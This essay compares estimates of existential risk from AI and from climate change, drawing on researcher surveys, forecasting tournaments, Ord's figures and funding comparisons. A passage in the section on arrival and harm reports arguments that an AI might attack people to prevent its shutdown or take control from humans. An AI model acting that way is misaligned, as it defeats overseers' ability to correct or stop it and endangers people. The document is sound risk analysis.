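In *The Precipice Revisited*, his talk on February 4, 2024, Ord repeated both figures and said none of his estimates had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen since he wrote the book, but that changes in the field of AI had not clearly raised or lowered the risk from it.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, said in an interview on May 5, 2023, soon after resigning from Google, that he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change" but that AI "might end up being more urgent" (Reuters, *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’ than climate change*, 2023). Fortune's headline, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat than climate change* (Daniel, 2023), is stronger than what he said, since he gave no probabilities and called climate change a huge risk too. He stressed that people know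 what to do about climate change ("just stop burning carbon"), whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

In *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, a Vox article of December 21, 2018, Kelsey Piper wrote that "most experts in the AI field" think AI "poses a much larger risk of total human extinction than climate change". The EA Handbook, a collection of readings on effective altruism, reposted the article in 2020. When a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum repeated the claim, a reader doubted that most AI researchers believed it. The writer checked Piper's link and found a paper that seemed only to summarize various risks, with no clear source for "most".

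Piper's stated reason is that analysts of existential risk think climate change is unlikely to cause extinction, but those analysts are not the AI experts whose views she was reporting. Her claim may still be true. Researchers who give AI the surveys' median 5 percent would agree with it if they put the risk of extinction from climate change well below that, but ESPAI doesn't ask respondents to compare the two.

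In *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, a Spectator column from early 2024, Sean Thomas called AI a much greater and more imminent threat than climate change. P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction or enslavement. Thomas lists 18 such estimates, from under 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun, then at Meta) to over 99 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The middle figure is close to 30 percent, about six times the median in the researcher surveys. Many of the estimates come from people known for worrying about AI, and those he calls "true experts" include Lina Khan and the founder of a cryptocurrency. Thomas also compares the worst outcome for AI with a fairly ordinary one for climate change, with more hurricanes and perhaps flooding in London.

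80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives the fullest version of the argument and adds a moral step to the four premises. For people alive today, a war that kills everyone is only slightly worse than one that kills 99 percent of humanity, but it also prevents all future generations from existing. By the organization's rough count, there could be another million generations if civilization recovered from the less deadly war. For anyone who gives those generations much weight, a small chance of extinction can outweigh a great deal of certain damage.

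### The sum

Survey answers from 2023 imply about a 26 percent chance of superintelligence by 2060. The median researcher gives a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI will be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Multiplying the two gives

0.26 × 0.05 = 0.013, or 1.3 percent

This is 13 times Ord's figure for climate change. The table shows the result when the chance of arrival is halved or doubled, and when other estimates replace the whole product.

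| Estimate of the risk from AI | Result | Compared with Ord's 0.1 percent for climate change |
|---|---|---|
| 13 percent arrival × 5 percent harm | 0.65 percent | 6.5 times |
| 26 percent arrival × 5 percent harm | 1.3 percent | 13 times |
| 52 percent arrival × 5 percent harm | 2.6 percent | 26 times |
| XPT superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38 percent | about 4 times |
| XPT AI experts, extinction by 2100 | 3 percent | 30 times |
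| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 10 percent | 100 times |

The XPT figures are medians from the 2022 tournament on existential risks, which Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute summarize. These medians already account for the chance that advanced AI never arrives, so multiplying them by 26 percent would count that chance twice.

Changing the arrival date has a limited effect on the result. If superintelligence were certain to arrive by 2060, the 1.3 percent would rise to 5 percent, less than four times as much. Someone who accepts the 5 percent chance of harm would have to put the chance of arrival by 2060 below 2 percent to rank AI below climate change, because 0.02 × 0.05 is 0.001. Even the much later dates for full automation of labor imply about a 10 percent chance of arrival by then.

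Estimates of harm vary far more. The figures in Thomas's list differ by a factor of about 10,000. If they are read as the chance of disaster once superintelligence exists, and the chance that it arrives is 26 percent, then the total risk is below 0.003 percent using LeCun's figure and about 26 percent using Yudkowsky's. With that chance of arrival, AI is a larger risk than climate change only for people who put the chance of disaster from superintelligence above about 0.4 percent.

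The questionnaire that followed the tournament is a more direct test. Forecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070. The median was 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for AI experts. Without that assumption, the same people's median estimates for extinction by AI had been 0.225 and 2 percent. Assuming that AGI arrives therefore narrows the gap between the groups only from ninefold to sixfold, so most of their disagreement is about what happens after it arrives. The comparison is rough because the questionnaire did not specify the cause of extinction.

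The 1.3 percent is also rough. The researchers gave their 5 percent for a world with human-level AI, not necessarily superintelligence. Multiplying it by the 57 percent chance of HLMI by 2060 gives 2.9 percent. They also set no deadline for the harm, so some of it might come long after 2060. Ord's figures cover a century and include permanent collapse, while extinction in XPT meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject all of these numbers as a basis for policy.

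Another weakness is that the table compares some people's estimates for AI with one man's estimate for climate change. The 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave extinction by AI a median probability of 0.088 percent, slightly less than Ord's figure for climate change. But *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. Forecasters that skeptical about AI would probably also give climate change less than 1 in 1,000.

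It would be better to compare one person's estimates of both risks, but the size of the gap would still depend on the person. In Hadshar's table, Ord considers AI 100 times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity's prospects, while the superforecasters consider it only about five times as likely to cause extinction. Hadshar nevertheless writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks.

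### From arrival to harm

A superintelligent machine could exist for decades without harming anyone. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that it would need people to supply its electricity, chips and repairs until machines ran the whole economy, from mines to power stations, so until then it would have good reason to keep people alive. They say people could intervene at each step toward such an economy, and they expect the steps to take a long time because robots improve more slowly than software.

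XPT participants added that killing everyone would be very hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. This may help explain why superforecasters gave a 2.13 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 0.38 percent chance that it would cause extinction. Other participants argued that an AI might attack people to stop them from shutting it down, or use up resources they need to survive, and that it might need to succeed only once.

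The argument from dependence is convincing if superintelligence appears next year, but weaker if it appears after companies have spent twenty years automating mines and factories for ordinary commercial reasons. The argument also does little to rule out Ord's broader kind of catastrophe, because a machine could keep people alive to run power stations and still take control away from them.

One of Ord's reasons for hope has weakened since his 2024 talk. He pointed out that language models, unlike the game-playing systems that had worried him earlier, are not inherently agents (systems that act to achieve goals). He also expected that people would be able to build powerful agents from them, and AI companies have now done so.

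### Could climate change end civilization?

80,000 Hours bases its answer on the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The most likely warming is 2 to 3°C. Even in the worst scenarios, with 6°C of warming, most of the Earth would remain habitable. At 5°C, maize yields near the equator would fall by about 24 percent, which could cause famines, but wheat yields in temperate regions would probably rise. The most pessimistic economic studies suggest that climate change could cut world output by 30 percent. If economies otherwise keep growing by 2.5 percent a year, people in 75 years would be about four times as rich as today instead of six times.

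Ord says two developments have made extreme warming less likely. Emissions are now on a path between the lower two of the four standard scenarios. *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report, also describes the worst of those scenarios as unlikely. Scientists have also learned more about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. For about forty years, they thought doubling its concentration would probably cause between 1.5 and 4.5°C of warming. The IPCC has narrowed this range to between 2.5 and 4°C, and is 95 percent sure the figure is below 5°C.

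The IPCC report is weaker evidence against collapse than 80,000 Hours suggests, because it reviews existing research and scientists have done little research on the worst cases. *Climate endgame*, by Kemp, Xu and colleagues, calls the possibility that warming could cause worldwide collapse or extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". ScienceBlog's *Climate change* reports that the researchers want the IPCC to devote a whole report to catastrophic outcomes, starting with the loss of a tenth of the world's population.

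Much of the danger is also indirect. For example, drought or mass migration could help start a war between nuclear powers. A forum discussion of 80,000 Hours' *Climate change problem profile* quotes the organization's guess that climate change adds roughly 1 in 1,000 to other existential risks, at most ten times its direct risk. One reader objected that almost no serious researcher expects climate change to wipe out humanity directly, and asked for the reasoning behind the indirect figure. That reasoning matters because the third premise depends mainly on the indirect risk.

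XPT has no forecast of extinction from climate change. The organizers left it out on the advice of experts, who thought climate change acts too slowly to kill a tenth of humanity within five years, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. In pilot interviews, climate experts also said they would give extinction an extremely low probability.

Another panel of superforecasters did consider it. *Superforecasting long term risks and climate change* summarizes 22 forecasts by the company Good Judgment, including a 1 percent chance that humanity will die out by 2100 with climate change as a necessary cause, though perhaps not the only one. Most of the panel saw no path to extinction but thought billions of deaths were possible.

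If Good Judgment's 1 percent is right, climate change is a greater extinction risk than AI by the XPT superforecasters' estimate for AI (0.38 percent) and a slightly smaller one by the researcher surveys' estimate (1.3 percent). But the Good Judgment question covers any extinction that would not have happened without climate change, including one caused directly by nuclear war or AI. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1 percent, so both panels can be right only if almost every path to extinction involves climate change, which seems unlikely. Good Judgment's figure may also be too high because people who answer in percentages tend to overstate very small risks.

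### Counting deaths by 2060

Climate change is already causing measurable damage, and it can rank above AI if the goal is to prevent deaths in the next few decades. XPT superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI by 2050 at 0.03 percent, which is an expected 2.4 million deaths in a world of eight billion people. The World Health Organization (WHO) has projected that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, undernutrition, malaria and diarrhea. That adds up to 5 million deaths, about twice the expected number from extinction by AI.

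But the order is easy to change. If the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by AI rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 0.1 percent in 2060, or 8 million expected deaths. Climate change would kill 7.5 million people by then if deaths continued at the WHO's rate. Including AI disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity but not everyone raises the expected deaths from AI to at least 8 million by 2050. But the WHO figure is also incomplete, because it covers only four causes of death. The AI experts' estimate of a 1.1 percent chance of extinction by 2050 gives 88 million expected deaths, far more than the WHO projects.

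An expected 2.4 million deaths from AI is also very different from 5 million deaths from climate change, because it is the average of a 99.97 percent chance that nobody dies in this way and a 0.03 percent chance that nearly everybody does. A health minister might reasonably give priority to the climate deaths, which will almost certainly occur, while someone mainly concerned with humanity's survival would give priority to AI.

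If losses are measured in economic output, climate change can rank above AI even with the researchers' higher estimate for AI. A 1.3 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 1.3 percent of world output. A one-in-ten chance of the 30 percent cut in the most pessimistic climate studies would be an expected loss of 3 percent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the comparison shows that the fourth premise is incomplete until someone specifies which losses count. 80,000 Hours would reply that these calculations leave out future generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from slower growth.

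### Physics and opinion

Climate projections are based on physics and observation. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 model projections published since 1970 with the warming that followed, and found that 10 were consistent with it. Surveys of AI researchers have no comparable record for the arrival of human-level machines, and the dates researchers give can shift by decades when the question is worded differently. Someone who trusts tested methods therefore has reason to give the first premise less weight than a warming forecast.

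The argument compares the chances that AI and climate change will end civilization, and neither chance can be calculated from physics. Ord divides climate damage into how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes, and how much harm the warming does. The second is mostly a question of physics. Whether societies would survive severe famine, migration and war is a matter of judgment, and Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change is as much a personal estimate as his 1 in 10 for AI.

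Holden Karnofsky used climate change to answer the complaint that there is no established science of advanced AI. In the 2021 post where he estimated even odds by 2060, he asked readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and that there was no field of climate science. He argued that it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for the field to develop before trying to cut emissions.

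The comparison is a good answer to people who want to do nothing until experts agree, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is equally real. Long before climate science became a large field, people could work out from basic physics that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated by how much. No equivalent theory connects an AI system's abilities with the harm it will do.

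### What the next dollar would achieve

In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), 80,000 Hours explains that it ranks problems by how much good additional work would do, given what society already spends on them, so a problem can rank higher without being the larger danger. Philanthropists spend about $6–10 billion a year on climate change, not counting spending by governments and companies. The organization estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. Even if each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be less than a tenth of climate philanthropy.

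This imbalance is a reason to favor AI only if more money would help. Hadshar points out that if nobody can reduce the risk from AI, its size makes no difference. Hinton's remark that it is unclear what to do about AI is therefore a reason to do more research, but also to expect less from each dollar. The 1.3 percent calculation puts the existential risk from AI at 13 times that from climate change. On those figures, extra money would reduce existential risk more if spent on AI, unless the share of climate risk it could remove was more than 13 times the share of AI risk it could remove. Nobody has measured either share. Money spent on climate change can also prevent deaths and save property even if civilization was never in danger.

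The XPT organizers asked participants to allocate three budgets among catastrophic risks: an additional $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of the first two. By the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and put AI second. They probably thought nuclear risk deserved more in total than AI but that people were already spending more on it.

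### The charge of distraction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, which many leading researchers and executives signed, did not mention climate change. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, argued that other risks from AI are as important and much more urgent.

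Richards and colleagues support some research on the risk of extinction from AI, but think that making it a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. Attention, money and the number of laws governments can pass each year are all limited. Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritizing AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any problem that would do finite harm.

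The calculation above doesn't have this flaw, since it uses a finite loss and a probability of around 1 percent. The philosopher Huw Price similarly replies in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species.

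Price's rule is a good reason to take AI risk seriously but doesn't put AI ahead of climate change. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is 10,000 times Price's limit, so both require action under the rule. Price wants people to address the short-term and long-term risks of AI together instead of choosing between them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and some in Britain. Participants saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. In the first and third experiments, the headlines about existential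 risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people still considered more likely than a catastrophe.

One result is consistent with the charge. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk expected the effects of immediate harms to be less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and there was no such effect in the larger third experiment.

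These experiments measured what members of the public thought after reading a few headlines. Legislators and funders could move their time and money from one problem to another without any change in public opinion. The reported results also compare two kinds of AI risk, so they can't show whether fear of AI reduces concern about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how important other societal issues were, but their article does not give the answers. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

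Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest a different reason to doubt that warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns. They argue that such warnings have failed to mobilize the public for long, and that people worry more when they hear about nearer harms from AI, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If so, the warnings are more likely to be ineffective than to distract the public from climate change.

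### Planning for both

Climate researchers may have to plan for AI whichever problem matters more. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint, notes that dangers from AI may materialize faster than many climate impacts. It describes three broad scenarios for AI and considers how climate scientists might change their public communication, their graduate training and the balance between near-term and long-term research. It doesn't recommend a single response.

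The prospect of advanced AI gives some reason to favor climate work that brings benefits early. A project that protects people from heat in the 2030s is useful whatever happens to AI later, but a plan for cutting emissions in the 2070s might be obsolete if superintelligent machines had transformed the economy by then, for better or worse. However, the survey answers behind the 26 percent chance of superintelligence by 2060 imply a 74 percent chance that it will not exist by then. In that case, people in 2060 will have to deal with whatever warming they have failed to prevent, without superintelligent help.
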